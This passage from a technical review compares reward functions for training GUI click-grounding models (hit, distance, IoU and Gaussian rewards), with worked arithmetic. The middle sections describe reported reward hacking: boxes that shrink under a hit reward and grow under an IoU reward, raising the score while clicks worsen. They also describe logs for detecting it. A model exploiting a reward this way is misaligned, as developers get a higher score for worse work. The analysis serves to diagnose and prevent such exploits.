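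Lian and colleagues report that their reward improved a 3-billion-parameter model by 10% on ScreenSpot-Pro. They seem to mean a relative improvement, since elsewhere they describe a rise from 39.5% to 48.7% as 23%. The finished model scored 37.9%, so the gain was probably about 3.4 points, or 54 test items. Of these results, this is the most relevant to small targets. Because the reward is zero everywhere outside the box, the gain can't come from rewarding near misses more than distant ones.

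When every click in a group misses, Lian and colleagues crop the screenshot to 60% of its width and height, keeping the target inside the crop, and sample again, for up to four attempts in total. Without this step, 19% to 38% of the samples in the first pass over the data would have given no signal. They credit the cropping with an improvement of 12.4%, slightly more than they credit to the reward.

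NaviMaster's ablation replaced the distance reward with a fixed-radius one. Accuracy on AndroidControl was 1.8 points higher with the distance reward when the model received only the overall goal, and 1.1 points higher when it received an instruction for each step. On Where2Place, which tests whether a model can locate free spots in photographs, the gain was 9 points, though that test has only 100 images. The ablation changed the reward's range as well as its shape, because the fixed radius was 20 pixels and the distance reward extended to 200. A 20-pixel radius gives few positive rewards and is much stricter than AndroidControl's own test.

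Chen and colleagues used their hybrid reward in one run, starting from a model they had already trained on labelled examples. The model's hit rate rose from 84.6% to 87.7%. All their percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 items, which would make the improvement two clicks. They didn't compare the hybrid with a plain hit reward, so the only reason so far to prefer it is its design.

These experiments don't establish that training with a distance reward works better than well-run training with a hit reward. This is consistent with MAI-UI, which reports that dense rewards performed about as well as the simpler rule.

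### Two likely targets and the space between them

How the reward falls with distance can matter when the model is unsure which element the instruction means. SE-GUI's formula, (1 − d/D)², squares the whole expression, while a close variant, 1 − (d/D)², squares only the fraction. Both give 1 at the centre and 0 at the farthest corner, and they are easy to mix up.

Suppose a screen has two gear icons 400 pixels apart, each equally likely to be the target, and D is 2,000. A model that clicks one of the icons is right half the time and 400 pixels off the other half, while a model that clicks the empty space midway between them is always 200 pixels off.

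| Formula | Average reward for committing to one icon | Reward for the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − d/D)² | (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1 − (d/D)² | (1 + 0.96)/2 = 0.98 | 0.99 |

With the second formula, a click that is certain to miss earns the highest average reward. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so one large error loses more reward than two moderate ones. Squared-error losses lead to averaging for the same reason. The first formula is steepest near the target and flattens out further away, which favours a guess with some chance of being exactly right. With a straight line, as in LPO's distance factor, the two clicks earn the same average reward. With FDC-Ground's curve, the guess earns much more, 0.58 against 0.40, even before the hit bonus.

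Adding a hit term normally makes committing score higher than the midpoint. If a hit is worth an extra 1, committing gains 0.5 on average and the midpoint gains nothing. Committing then totals 1.32 under the first formula and 1.48 under the second, compared with 0.81 and 0.99 for the midpoint. Without a hit term, the second formula gives the midpoint the higher score, but a hit term of just over 0.02 would be enough to reverse that.

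This assumes that a click aimed at an icon lands on it. If clicks scatter so widely that only 1% of those aimed at the correct icon hit it, a hit term of 1 adds only 0.005 to the average reward for committing to one icon. The scatter lowers the distance reward equally for both strategies, so the midpoint keeps its 0.01 lead in distance reward and still has the higher average reward overall. The two strategies break even at a hit rate of 2%. The second formula is therefore most likely to do harm with weak models and tiny targets, the cases where developers have most reason to want a distance reward.

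### Why the theory of reward shaping doesn't help

Adding an extra reward to guide learning is called reward shaping, and a classic result describes when it is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best behaviour stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

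The potential Φ can be almost any score for how promising a state is, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. An agent moving a pointer in small steps could earn a bonus for each step towards a button and lose it for each step away. Over a whole sequence, the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent can't gain extra reward by moving back and forth.

In click prediction, the model sees a screenshot, gives one answer, and the task ends. The guarantee requires the potential to be the same at every ending, usually zero, so the shaping term reduces to −Φ(screenshot). This term is the same for all eight clicks, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean. A bonus that depends on where the click landed is not covered by the theorem and can change which answer gets the highest reward, as it does with the gear icons.

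When the model is certain of the target, a closeness bonus doesn't conflict with accuracy, because the centre of the box is also a hit. The two can conflict when the model has to choose between imperfect answers.

### When every click is already a hit

Suppose all eight clicks in a group hit, and a distance reward gives four of them 0.99 and the other four 0.97. Under SE-GUI's formula with D = 2,000, these rewards correspond to distances of about 10 and 30 pixels from the centre. The mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 for the closer clicks and −1 for the others. Four hits and four misses have the same advantages under the hit reward, so training lowers the probability of the four farther clicks as strongly as if they had missed.

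When all eight clicks hit the target, a hit bonus doesn't help, because every click receives it and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it out. The bonus favours hits over misses only in groups that contain both. As the model improves, all-hit groups become more common, so a growing share of training goes into moving correct clicks towards the centre.

Omitting the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, shrinks these advantages to +0.01 and −0.01. With the same bonus of 1 for a hit, a group of four hits and four misses would have advantages of about ±0.5, so accuracy would again influence training much more than closeness to the centre. The hybrid reward is the same everywhere inside the box, so hits closer to the centre get no extra reward.

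### Where pressure towards the centre is worth having

A hit reward already favours aiming at an element's centre, because scattered clicks produce more hits when the model aims there. Lian and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they object that a hit reward steers a model towards the element's boundaries instead of its core. A centre-seeking reward can still speed up the last part of the model's shift towards the centre.

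Suppose the target is 76 pixels wide, the model aims 20 pixels to one side of the centre, and its clicks scatter horizontally with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. About 96% of the clicks hit. All eight clicks hit in 75% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups under the hit reward. With a distance reward, it could learn from them to aim closer to the centre, which could raise the hit rate to nearly 100%.

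Centred clicks can also help a later step in the system. On high-resolution screens, Lian and colleagues divide the screenshot into four overlapping parts, get one click from each, and crop a small image around every click. A second model then selects the image that matches the instruction. If a click were near the edge of a button, the crop would cut off part of the button.

Rewarding closeness to the centre has almost no benefit on an 800 × 600 pixel panel. A click 100 pixels from the centre hits the panel as reliably as one at the centre, so a model that learns to prefer the centre gains no accuracy. The same is true of most clicks along a wide search bar. If the labelled box is shifted from the element's true position, the reward also pulls correct clicks towards the wrong centre.

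A developer who needs a distance reward only to get a learning signal from groups in which every click misses can therefore give all clicks inside the box the same reward. Rewarding clicks more as they near the centre makes more sense for small targets, or when a later step depends on a centred click. In those cases, scaling the distance by the size of the box, as UI-AGILE does, is safer than measuring it in pixels.

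## Rewarding box overlap, and how models exploit box size

If a grounding model outputs a box, the reward can compare the whole box with the target box instead of testing one point. The usual measure is IoU, the boxes' shared area divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. In the album example from *SeeClick*, suppose a model predicts a box of the right size but 0.05 too far to the right. The two boxes share a width of 0.13 and together cover a width of 0.23, so the IoU is 0.57.

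The reward can be continuous, equal to the IoU itself, or thresholded, equal to 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Kang and colleagues used the thresholded form by default before trying other rewards. *GRASP* (2025), a method for locating regions in geospatial images, also uses it, but adds a softer reward for the box's position and size because a fixed threshold reduces IoU to a yes-or-no signal.

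If the centre of the predicted box is outside the target, at least half of the box's area is outside too, so the IoU can't exceed 0.5. A miss therefore always gets zero under the thresholded reward, but can get up to 0.5 under the continuous one.

Many hits also earn no reward because their IoU is below the threshold. When a box of the right size slides sideways, its centre stays inside the target until the shift reaches half the box's width, but its IoU falls to 0.5 at a third of the width. For a 40-pixel icon, the box loses the reward after about 13 pixels, although its centre stays inside the target for 20. If the box slides equally far sideways and downwards, it loses the reward after only about 7 pixels in each direction.

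### What a box is for

A click needs only a point, so a designer who asks for a box should have another use for it, such as deciding when to zoom in. In *AdaZoom-GUI*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter model to output both a click and a box. If the box is small, the system enlarges the area around the click and runs the model again. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 61.6% to 70.6%. On ScreenSpot-v2, zooming only for small boxes raised accuracy slightly, from 94.3% to 94.5%, while zooming every time lowered it to 91.6%.

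*GUI-C²* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) allows up to two zooms. The first happens when the predicted box covers less than 3% of the screenshot, and the second when the next box covers less than 1.5% of the enlarged view or touches the edge of that view. Its 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro with zooming and 37.0% without.

Some tasks require a region as the answer. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) trains one model for several tasks. It rewards IoU when the model has to outline an object, but uses the hit reward for GUI clicks.

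Overlap can also provide a training signal when all eight answers hit, because their boxes usually differ in IoU. It is less useful for distant misses, because every box that doesn't touch the target has an IoU of 0. *GUI-Eyes* (2026), which rewards a model for choosing a good region to enlarge, therefore adds a term for how close the region's centre is to the target.

### Mixing overlap with hits

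The reward in *InfiGUI-R1* rises with IoU up to a threshold of 0.7 and then stays flat:

$$r_{\text{box}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\mathrm{IoU}}{0.7}\right)$$

*InfiGUI-R1* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format a weight of 0.1. Depending on the task, the accuracy score can be this box reward or a hit reward for a predicted point. The paper lists the box and hit rewards separately and gives no relative weight for them. The box reward varies continuously below the threshold, although *GUI-G²* calls it sparse.

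It is unclear how much the box reward affected clicking. In the InfiGUI-R1 prompt that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, the model must answer with a point. The training data also included 4,000 examples from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and the box reward may have applied mainly to those.

*AdaZoom-GUI* combines the two kinds of reward explicitly:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{point}} + (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{box}}$$

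The point part contains a hit reward and the box part contains continuous IoU, each with its own format check. Pei and colleagues say only that λ is between 0 and 1. Its value matters because the click and the box are separate outputs, so a model can draw a perfect box and still click outside the target. If the format scores are equal, λ must be above 0.5 to guarantee that every hit earns more than every miss.

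*GUI-C²* weights format at 0.1, the click score at 0.6 and IoU at 0.3 in its total reward. The click score is weighted 0.6 for a hit and 0.4 for closeness to the target, so a hit adds 0.36 to the total, slightly more than the 0.30 for a perfect box.

Li, Hao and colleagues also tried other weights. With 0.5 for the click and 0.4 for IoU, which makes a perfect box worth more than a hit, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 45.7% instead of 46.4%. With 0.7 for the click and 0.2 for IoU, it was 46.1%. The largest gap is about 11 test items. Yuan and colleagues found that changing only the random seed for training can move accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 by up to 2.6 points. All three settings include an IoU term, so they don't show whether the term helps.

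### Two exploits that run in opposite directions

Zhou and colleagues trained one model with the hit reward and another with the IoU reward to isolate the effect of each. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and sampled 300 training examples each from the mobile, web and desktop domains. The model answered with a box, whose centre counted as the click. They used eight rollouts per example and no KL penalty.

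Accuracy, IoU and relative box size were tracked on the original ScreenSpot during training. Relative box size is the predicted box's width plus height, divided by the screenshot's width plus height.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | IoU | Predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Rose | Fell later in training | Shrank |
| IoU | Fell | Rose | Grew |

Models tended to exploit the hit reward by predicting boxes smaller than the target, and exploited the IoU reward by predicting boxes much larger than it.

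Zhou and colleagues call both effects reward hacking, but the one under the IoU reward does more practical harm. Under the hit reward, the clicks improved as intended, and the shrinking matters only if something else uses the box, such as a rule for zooming. Training with the IoU reward raised the score but made the clicks worse, so an agent trained this way would fail more often.

### Why the hit reward lets boxes shrink

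A hit test uses only the centre of the predicted box. A 10-pixel box and a 120-pixel box with the same centre earn the same reward, so the reward does not constrain box size. A KL penalty might have kept the boxes closer to their original size, but these runs had none.

This explains why the size could change, but not why it fell. According to Zhou and colleagues, training selects smaller boxes because they capture the core of the target better. This could happen because the model writes a box's left edge before its right edge. If the target runs from 100 to 140 pixels across and the model has already written 100 for the left edge, any right edge up to 180 puts the centre inside the target. A box that is too narrow therefore still hits, but one more than twice the target's width misses.

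The same holds whenever the first corner lands inside the target, because a small enough box then always hits and a large one may miss. Oversized boxes would miss more often among the sampled answers, so training would make them less likely.

### Why the IoU reward makes boxes grow

When the predicted box has the right centre, IoU is highest at exactly the right size, but a box that is too large loses less IoU than one that is too small by the same percentage. A box with sides 20% too long scores 1/1.2² = 0.69, and one with sides 20% too short scores 0.8² = 0.64. A model that is unsure of the size therefore does slightly better by guessing large.

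This can't explain much growth in box size. Suppose the target is a 40-pixel square, and the side of the predicted square is equally likely to be any length within 8 pixels of the length the model aims for. The best length to aim for is √(40² + 8²), or 40.8 pixels, only 2% longer than the target's side.

Errors in position give a stronger incentive to predict a larger box. If a box of the right size is shifted sideways by half its width, its centre lies on the edge of the target. The table shows how the IoU of this shifted box changes as it gets wider while its centre and height stay the same.

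| Width compared with the target | IoU |
|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.33 |
| 1.5 times | 0.43 |
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 2.5 times | 0.40 |

IoU peaks when the box is twice the right width, which is just wide enough to cover the target. This raises the reward by half without moving the click. The extra size has to be along the axis of the error, however. Making the box 1.5 times as large in both directions lowers the IoU to 0.30.

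The incentive to predict large boxes is strongest when most of the boxes in a group don't touch the target at all. Suppose a 32-pixel box is centred 40 pixels to the right of a 32-pixel icon. Its IoU is 0, while a 96-pixel box with the same centre reaches the icon and has an IoU of 0.08. If one rollout gives the large box and seven give the small one, the large box gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The hit reward would give the same advantage to a single hit among seven misses, but here the large box's click is no better than the others.

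Object detection researchers had run into a similar problem. *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) describes how training with generalised IoU, a popular loss, first enlarges the predicted box until it overlaps the target and only then improves the fit. It proposes also penalising the distance between the centres of the two boxes.

*InterpIoU* (2025) found that adding a distance penalty doesn't always prevent boxes from growing. In a simulation that started with two separate boxes, five IoU-based losses, including the one with the distance penalty, produced greatly oversized boxes during optimization. These losses adjust the coordinates directly, whereas GRPO reinforces sampled answers, so the result shows only that box growth is a known side effect of rewarding overlap.

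Enlarging a box doesn't by itself move its centre, so growth alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. Another likely reason is that IoU can be higher for a miss than for a hit. On a 40-pixel square target, a box 80 pixels wide and 40 high can have its centre 2 pixels outside the target and still have an IoU of 0.46. A 10-pixel square box at the exact centre is a hit, but its IoU is only 0.06. If both appear in a group, training favours the miss.

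Li, Hao and colleagues describe the opposite problem when IoU is the reward for choosing a region to enlarge. They say it makes the region so tight that a small error leaves the target out entirely. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, because an enlarged view needs some of the target's surroundings, and a box with an IoU of 1 includes none.

### GUI-G1's box-size term

The obvious repair is to add the hit and IoU rewards together. Zhou and colleagues found that one of the two could still dominate the training, so they added a third term meant to control size. It starts by scoring how close each predicted edge is to the matching edge of the target. For the left edge, with W as the width of the screenshot, the closeness is

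$$s_1 = 1 - \frac{|\hat{x}_1 - x_1|}{W}$$

The right edge has a closeness s₂ of the same form. For the top and bottom edges, s₃ and s₄ divide the error by the screenshot's height. The box-size term is

$$r_{\text{size}} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{s_1} + \dfrac{1}{s_2} + \dfrac{1}{s_3} + \dfrac{1}{s_4}}$$

This is the harmonic mean of the four closeness values, an average that a single low value pulls down more than it would an ordinary mean. The term equals 1 when all four edges are right. The full reward is

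$$r = r_{\text{hit}} + 0.25\, \mathrm{IoU} + 0.125\, r_{\text{size}}$$

Zhou and colleagues report that adding the term improved both accuracy and IoU and brought the predicted boxes closer to the right size. Their final model scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but those scores don't measure the effect of the reward alone, because the model also used a prompt without reasoning and a modified training objective.

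When trained with this term alone, the model stopped producing answers in the correct format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that because even badly placed boxes earn a reward, training updates the model on uninformative answers. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would make this worse, since tiny differences between eight wrong boxes would produce a full-strength update. But this explanation is incomplete, because the term should have taught the format if an unreadable answer earned 0 and a readable one nearly 1.

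### Does the term control size?

The formula's weakness is that it divides pixel errors by the screen size. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, a 120-pixel box centred on a 40-pixel target has nine times the target's area and an IoU of 0.11. Each edge is 40 pixels out of place, but that is only about 1% of the screen's width or 2% of its height, so the size term is still about 0.986.

The table scores this box and four others on the same target.

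| Predicted box | Hit | IoU | Size term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.38 |
| 10-pixel box, same centre | 1 | 0.06 | 0.995 | 1.14 |
| 120-pixel box, same centre | 1 | 0.11 | 0.986 | 1.15 |
| 80 × 40 box, centre 22 pixels to the right | 0 | 0.46 | 0.997 | 0.24 |
| Right size, 40 pixels too far right and too low | 0 | 0 | 0.986 | 0.12 |

The full reward ranks every hit above every miss and the exact box first, but the size term contributes almost nothing to this ranking. The full reward is 0.224 lower for the 120-pixel box than for the exact box. The IoU term accounts for 0.222 of that difference and the size term for 0.002.

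The last row shows that the size term measures how far the edges are out of place rather than the size of the box. The box in that row has exactly the right dimensions, but its size term is the same as that of the box three times too wide and too high, because all four edges are again 40 pixels out of place.

The size term has more influence on ordinary screens, where targets take up a larger share of the image. On a 1280 × 720 screenshot, a target with the average area in the original ScreenSpot would be a square about 136 pixels on each side. If the predicted box is three times too wide and three times too high, the size term falls to 0.85 and accounts for 8% of the loss in reward instead of under 1%. So the improvement that Zhou and colleagues saw on ScreenSpot could be real and still disappear with small targets on large screens.

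A better size term would compare the predicted box with the target. *MedReasoner* (2025), which locates structures in medical images, takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two boxes' areas, and does the same for their aspect ratios. A box with nine times the target's area then has the same error on any screen. Unlike the edge-based formula, this measure ignores position, so the reward needs another term for the box's location.

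*BiGrounder* uses a fixed tolerance in pixels when its model has to output a region:

$$r = 0.8\, e^{-E} + 0.2\, \mathrm{IoU}, \qquad E = \delta_{c_x}^4 + \delta_{c_y}^4 + 0.5\,\delta_w^4 + 0.5\,\delta_h^4$$

The δ values are the pixel errors in the centre's two coordinates and the box's width and height, each divided by 6. The 120-pixel box around the 40-pixel target now earns only 0.02. But the same pixel tolerance applies to large elements. If the box for an 800 × 600 panel is 12 pixels too wide, an error of 1.5%, the exponential part is almost zero and the total is about 0.2.

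### What normalisation within the group rescues

GRPO's rescaling makes the size term matter when the hit and IoU terms are tied across all the boxes. If none of the eight boxes overlaps the target, the hit and IoU terms are 0 for all of them, and only the size term varies. Rescaling then turns reward differences of 0.002 into advantages of normal magnitude.

The term helps in such groups because it acts as a distance reward, giving boxes of the right size a higher score the closer they are to the target. This may be its most useful effect, although it has little to do with controlling size.

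Normalisation doesn't help when IoU also varies, because dividing the total by one number doesn't change the proportions between the terms. In the earlier group with a 32-pixel icon, the 96-pixel box gains 0.020 from the weighted IoU term for reaching the icon. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, it loses only 0.001 from the weighted size term, so it still gets an advantage of +2.65.

*GDPO* (2026) instead proposes normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. Suppose a group on the 40-pixel target has four exact boxes and four 120-pixel boxes. All eight are hits, so the hit term contributes nothing. The IoU and size terms each give +1 to the exact boxes and −1 to the others. With weights of 0.25 for IoU and 0.125 for size, the size term supplies a third of the combined advantage, compared with under 1% before.

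However, separate normalisation also magnifies meaningless differences. If all eight boxes are within a pixel or two of the target, the size term still produces advantages as large as usual. *GroundAnything* (2026), which trains a model to find several objects at once, uses separate normalisation but also penalises oversized boxes directly. It subtracts the penalty from one of its two rewards, then normalises each reward separately before combining them.

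Some methods don't divide by the standard deviation. *GUI-C²* subtracts only the group's mean reward, and *InfiGUI-R1* subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts. With either method, a difference in box size that changes the reward by 0.002 would have almost no effect, even when every other reward term is tied.

### Predicting a point instead

A simpler remedy is to have the model output a point, which leaves no box to resize. Zhao and colleagues do this in *POINTS-GUI-G* with a plain hit reward. Kang and colleagues found that predicting a point with a hit reward worked better than predicting a box with either form of IoU as the reward.

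A point doesn't give the element's size, so the system can't use it to decide when to zoom, and the model can't answer tasks that ask for a region. The reward also loses the signal that overlap provides in groups where every click hits.

A model can instead output a click and a box separately, as in *AdaZoom-GUI* and *GUI-C²*. The hit reward then applies to the click and the IoU reward to the box, so the exploit of enlarging boxes no longer depends on where the click lands. It can still affect the system, which may not zoom in when the box is too large.

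How much oversized boxes matter depends on the zoom threshold. The average ScreenSpot-Pro target covers 0.07% of the screen, and *GUI-C²* makes its first zoom when the predicted box covers less than 3%. A box for the average target would have to be about 6.5 times too wide and too high to prevent that zoom. Moderate growth is therefore harmless for most small targets, but if the threshold were closer to the targets' real size, smaller errors would prevent the zoom.

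For ordinary clicking, training the model to predict a point, using a hit reward, is the better default. Adding a separate box is worthwhile when the system has a definite use for the box's size.

### Logs that reveal the exploit

The average reward rises under both exploits, so it can't be used to detect either. The most direct check is to log the predicted box's area divided by the target's area. Zhou and colleagues measure box size relative to the screenshot's dimensions, which can show that boxes are growing but not whether they have become too large for their targets.

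The median ratio is safer than the mean. If one box has nine times the target's area and another has a ninth of it, the mean is 4.6, which wrongly suggests that boxes are generally too large. Logging the ratio separately by target size also helps, since a few large panels can obscure the results for small icons.

The area ratio is most informative next to the hit rate and the average IoU on a fixed set of held-out examples.

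| Area ratio | Hit rate | IoU | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls below 1 | Rises | Falls | The hit reward is leaving size unconstrained |
| Rises above 1 | Falls | Rises | The IoU reward is favouring oversized boxes |
| Moves towards 1 | Rises | Rises | Both the clicks and the boxes are improving |

If the click is the centre of the box, the average IoU of the misses is also worth logging. A rise means the model is earning more reward for clicks that miss. If the model outputs a separate click, the hit rate should be computed both from the click and from the box's centre, because the two can diverge. The area ratio is also useful under the Gaussian coverage reward, which depends on the size of the predicted box too.

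## Gaussian point and coverage rewards

A Gaussian reward scores predictions on a bell-shaped curve that is wide for large targets and narrow for small ones. The best-known design is *GUI-G2* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025 as the preprint *GUI-G²*. It adds two scores for each predicted box. The Gaussian point reward depends on how close the box's centre is to the target's centre, and the Gaussian coverage reward depends on how well the two boxes match in position and size.

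### From a box to a bell curve

The first step turns each box into a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The distribution peaks at the centre of the box, and its standard deviations are proportional to the box's width w and height h:

$$\sigma_x = \alpha w, \qquad \sigma_y = \alpha h$$

Tang and colleagues set α to 0.5, so one standard deviation is the distance from the centre to an edge. If the predicted centre misses the target's centre by d_x across and d_y down, the point reward is

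$$r_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

Both standard deviations come from the target box, so the size of the predicted box has no effect on this score. The formula leaves out the factor 1/(2πσ_xσ_y) that a Gaussian density would include, so a perfect prediction earns 1 on any target. With that factor, a perfect prediction on a 40-pixel icon would earn 0.0004, and one on a larger element would earn even less.

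The arithmetic is easier with offsets measured in units of the target. Let u be the horizontal offset divided by the target's width, and v the vertical offset divided by its height. At α = 0.5 the point reward becomes

$$r_{\text{point}} = e^{-2(u^2 + v^2)}$$

At the middle of a side edge, u is 0.5 and v is 0, so the reward is 0.61. At a corner, u and v are both 0.5 and the reward is 0.37. One full width from the centre, the reward is 0.14.

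Scaling by the box's dimensions avoids the problem that most distance rewards have with wide elements. On the search bar 600 pixels wide and 40 high, a hit 250 pixels from the centre along the bar gets a reward of 0.71, while a miss 10 pixels above the middle of the top edge gets 0.32.

Some misses still earn more than some hits, because points with equal reward form an ellipse and the target box is a rectangle. The ellipse through the box's corners extends 0.71 box widths to either side of the centre, while the box extends 0.5. On a 40-pixel icon, a click up to 8 pixels outside the side edge can earn more than a hit at a corner.

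### The overlap of two bell curves

The coverage reward compares the predicted box's Gaussian, p, with the target's, t, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$r_{\text{coverage}} = \int \sqrt{p(\mathbf{x})\,t(\mathbf{x})}\; d\mathbf{x}$$

At each position on the screen, the coefficient multiplies the heights of the two curves and takes the square root, and the integral adds up the results. It is 1 if the curves are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For Gaussians the integral has an exact solution, so the program doesn't need to add anything up pixel by pixel:

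$$r_{\text{coverage}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{8}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{d} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_p\,\det\Sigma_t}}\right)$$

Here **d** is the offset between the centres, Σ_p and Σ_t contain the squared standard deviations of the two Gaussians, and Σ is their average. The first term in the exponent penalises distance relative to the average spread of the two boxes, so the same offset is penalised less when either box is larger. The second term penalises differences in size or shape. It is zero when the boxes have the same width and height and grows as they differ.

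If the predicted box is r times as wide and r times as high as the target, the formula at α = 0.5 reduces to

$$r_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{2r}{1+r^2}\; \exp\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{1+r^2}\right)$$

A centred box with twice or half the target's width and height therefore scores 0.8, against an IoU of 0.25. A centred box with three times the target's width and height scores 0.6, against an IoU of 0.11, so coverage penalises errors in size much less than IoU does.

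When the predicted box has the right size, r is 1 and coverage is exp(−(u² + v²)/2), which is the point reward's curve with twice the spread. *GUI-G²* justifies the coverage term by noting that a click usually works anywhere inside an element, but the term falls from 1 at the center to 0.88 at the middle of an edge and 0.78 at a corner. It may therefore act partly as a second, wider distance reward.

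The table gives both scores for a box of the right size.

| Position of the predicted centre | Point reward | Coverage reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's centre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Middle of a side edge | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Corner | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| One width from the centre | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Two widths from the centre | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Five widths from the centre | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |

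### How far does the signal reach?

In the last row of the table, a prediction five target widths away earns a point reward of 2 × 10⁻²², which is zero for most practical purposes. For a 40-pixel icon, that distance is 200 pixels. This makes it hard to accept, for small targets, Tang and colleagues' claim that their reward gives informative gradients at every position on the screen, so a model can learn from a prediction at any distance.

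The reach depends on the target's size. The next table assumes a square target and a predicted box of the same size whose centre is 200 pixels to one side of the target's centre.

| Target | Point reward | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|
| Icon, 40 pixels | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.000004 |
| Average ScreenSpot-Pro target on a 3840 × 2160 monitor, 76 pixels | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| Average ScreenSpot target on a 1280 × 720 screen, 136 pixels | 0.01 | 0.34 |
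| Panel, 400 pixels | 0.61 | 0.88 |

The reward extends furthest from the centre on large targets, where the model needs the least help. Hu and colleagues point out that targets on high-resolution screens can be smaller than 10 × 10 pixels. For a 10-pixel icon, the point reward falls to 0.01 only 15 pixels from the centre.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which could in principle scale even these tiny scores up into a usable training signal, and the advantage formula in *GUI-G²* has no term that prevents this. In practice, implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, so score differences far smaller than the constant produce almost no advantage. *GUI-AC* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the reward, includes such a constant but doesn't give its value. The model card for inclusionAI's released model, *GUI-G2-7B*, credits the VLM-R1 project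 for the training code but doesn't list a value either.

Suppose the constant is 0.0001, a common choice, and the target is a 40-pixel icon. If one box of the right size is 150 pixels away and the other seven are 200 pixels away, the nearest box gets an advantage of +1.97, compared with +2.65 without the constant. If the nearest box is 200 pixels away and the others are 250 pixels away, its advantage is only +0.03. The useful signal therefore ends between four and five icon widths from the target. With the point reward alone, it would end at about half that distance.

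*GUI-G²* supports the claim with a test on ten difficult ScreenSpot-v2 items that the starting model got wrong. During training with the Gaussian reward, the average distance between predictions and targets fell from 290 to 150 pixels, while under hit and IoU rewards it fluctuated between 200 and 400. But the training data came from other datasets, so the model never received a reward on those ten items. The fall in distance shows that learning carried over to new screens, but not that the reward guided predictions from 290 pixels away.

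GRPO never differentiates the reward, so the smoothness of the Gaussian curve matters less than the word "gradients" suggests. A reward that decreases linearly with distance also ranks distant misses, and the differences between its values don't vanish at 200 pixels.

### The remaining incentive to enlarge boxes

Near the target, the coverage reward largely removes the incentive to enlarge boxes that exists under an IoU reward. For example, if a predicted box is the same size as the target but centred on the target's side edge, doubling the box's width raises IoU from 0.33 to 0.50 but lowers coverage from 0.88 to 0.85.

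The incentive to enlarge the box returns when the centre is further away. If the centre is one width off, a box of the right size has a coverage of 0.61. Making it 1.5 times as wide and as high raises coverage to 0.68, even though the click hasn't moved. The larger box increases the average variance, which reduces the penalty for distance by more than the penalty for the wrong size.

The effect is strongest for distant misses. A 40-pixel box centred 200 pixels from a 40-pixel icon has a coverage of 0.000004. A 280-pixel box with the same centre has a coverage of 0.17, although it doesn't touch the icon. So when the box is far from the icon, the distance signal is almost gone and the strongest remaining signal favours a bigger box.

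The point reward doesn't correct this, because it gives both boxes the same score. The previous section described a group with seven 32-pixel boxes and one 96-pixel box, all centred 40 pixels to the side of a 32-pixel icon. Under the Gaussian rewards, the large box gets a total of 0.56 and the others get 0.50 each. Normalisation turns this small gap into an advantage of +2.65 for the large box, the same as under the IoU reward.

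Box growth might help temporarily. With a 280-pixel box, moving the centre from 200 to 160 pixels away raises coverage from 0.17 to 0.20, a difference that GRPO can easily use. Once the centre is close, shrinking the box raises the reward. The published experiments track distance to the target, not box size, so they don't show whether boxes grow and then shrink.

### When two neighbours are equally likely

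A Gaussian reward works well when candidate targets are far apart, but less well when they are close together. If two gear icons are 400 pixels apart, a click halfway between them earns practically nothing, while clicking one of them earns about half the maximum on average.

Suppose two elements of equal width are side by side, and the model gives each a 50% chance of being the target. The average reward at any point is half the sum of two bell curves, one centred on each element. A Gaussian curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its peak and upwards beyond that. If the centres are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, so the midpoint has the highest average reward. If they are more than two standard deviations apart, the single peak splits in two, which gives the model a reason to favour one element.

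At α = 0.5, two standard deviations equal one width, which is exactly the distance between the centres of two touching buttons. Even a slightly greater distance isn't enough to make full commitment the better choice. With centres s standard deviations apart, aiming at one centre earns more than aiming at the midpoint when

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + e^{-s^2/2}\right) > e^{-s^2/8}$$

This requires s to be above about 2.21, or a gap between the elements of at least 10% of their width. The coverage reward has twice the spread when the box is the right size, so adding it raises the required gap to about 32%.

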